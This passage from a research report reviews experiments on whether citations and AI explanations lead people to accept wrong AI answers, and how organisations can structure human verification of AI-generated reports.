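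Most of these participants were students or members of the public who had little to lose from a mistake. A lawyer who has to sign the document may well check more, but some lawyers have still filed documents that cite invented court decisions.

### Whether citations make people trust wrong answers

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some people saw answers without references or links, while others saw answers with links that were randomly assigned to be either valid or invalid (invented or broken). Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. Taken separately, only three of the nine topics showed a statistically significant effect.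 These included government policy on inflation, but not vaccines or gun control.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues also tested random citations, which they took from other participants' questions. They report that even these raised trust, but their results support this only weakly. Answers with random citations received lower ratings than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covered cases where participants had looked at a random citation's address. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 and uncited answers scored 7.73, a difference that was not significant. The random citations may have raised trust only until people looked at them. Five citations, whether relevant or random, raised trust no more than one did.

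Li and Aral's experiment is the better evidence that false citations can be persuasive. But it measured trust, so it can't show how many people accepted a wrong answer because of a link.

### What helps people notice errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did measure mistakes. They chose factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants agreed with the wrong answers at these rates:

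| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

Sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, while explanations made them more likely to accept one. All the sources were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer. That probably explains why this result looks better than Li and Aral's. Even so, participants who clicked on a source got only 37% of these questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click.

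Visible contradictions helped too. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so those questions may have been easier. Still, this is a good reason for a ledger to show conflicting records, such as R22 and R37, next to each other.

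Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran an experiment that comes closer to checking a report. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-extracted answers about three science articles, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. The last group had an explanation written by an AI model. The last two columns of the table follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance:

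| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who read AI explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others. This barely lowered their overall accuracy, because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. An organisation that tracked only accuracy and speed would conclude that the explanations worked well.

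The experiment was a harsh test of AI explanations because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An AI told to look for errors would probably have done better. Short extracts also have limits. For answers that combined several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the group given paragraphs was not statistically significant.

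### The case for AI-assisted checking

Some people argue that a person with AI help checks better than a person alone. The best evidence for this is the specialists' improvement in *DeepFact*, although there was no comparison group. Unlike the participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the specialists had to give their own verdict first.

Keeping human and AI judgements separate may be important. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy. In one experiment it draws on, ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 90% of false political headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones, so a person who recognises true headlines more reliably could compensate.

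People don't necessarily work this way when left to themselves. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed readers who checked articles against data with an AI tool. Some asked the AI first and then confirmed its answer by hand, some began by hand, and others did both in parallel. They trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. That is risky when the tools are built on similar models, because agreement may only mean that they share an error.

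Relying on help may also weaken a person's own skill. *Althea* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversations with a persuasive AI immediately made people better at judging news, but four weeks later they were worse at spotting false news without help.

The argument for AI assistance is convincing when the AI finds passages for a person to read, or gives a verdict that the person sees only after recording their own. For decisive claims, a person should therefore read the record and write down a verdict before looking at the AI's.

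### Influence that begins before the checking

An article in a CIA journal in June 2026 argues that AI-generated assessments influence analysts before they reach any conclusion. The system helps frame the problem and proposes the options, and the analyst ends up choosing among its ideas. Analysts may give the text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, especially when they are short of time. The article presents its author's views and contains no measurements, so it does not show how often this happens.

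The argument is plausible, and the experiment with AI explanations fits it, although that experiment looked at single answers, not at how a problem is framed. Someone who reads the Norwell memo before the file will probably look for signs of a conflict of interest, while someone who starts with the records may first notice that there are two people called Reyes.

The article recommends marking which parts of an analysis came from AI, recording the prompts, and reviewing cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. It also recommends combining several AI models with human judgement, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusion. The research on shared errors suggests that most of the variety in views will have to come from the people rather than the models.

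### The instruction to check everything

Irons and colleagues mention policies in law, and similar practices in research and healthcare, that make the person who uses an AI system responsible for its accuracy. In practice this often amounts to an instruction to check everything. That is reasonable, because any claim might be false and a checker can't know in advance which ones are. But people with the full article took 46 seconds per correct judgement, and at that rate 200 claims would take about two and a half hours. Those articles were short and written for a general audience. Contracts and bank records would take longer, and if nobody sets aside the time, the instruction mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

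Programs can and should check every identifier and quotation. It makes sense for people to check every claim if each one could do serious harm, as in a court filing, and if they have enough time. In most other reports, they will catch more of the important errors in the same time by checking the decisive claims first and then a random sample.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, recommends assigning the checking to a named tutor with expertise in the subject and counting it in that tutor's workload. It also recommends logging the time spent and the changes made to each item, so that a decline in checking shows.

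A log that shows no changes could mean that the reports were good or that nobody read them closely. An organisation can find out which by adding some false claims to the reports, as *DeepFact* did. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted claims, their recall is around 60%, and the organisation can adjust its sampling limits accordingly. Someone must then remove the planted claims before the report goes to anyone who might act on it.
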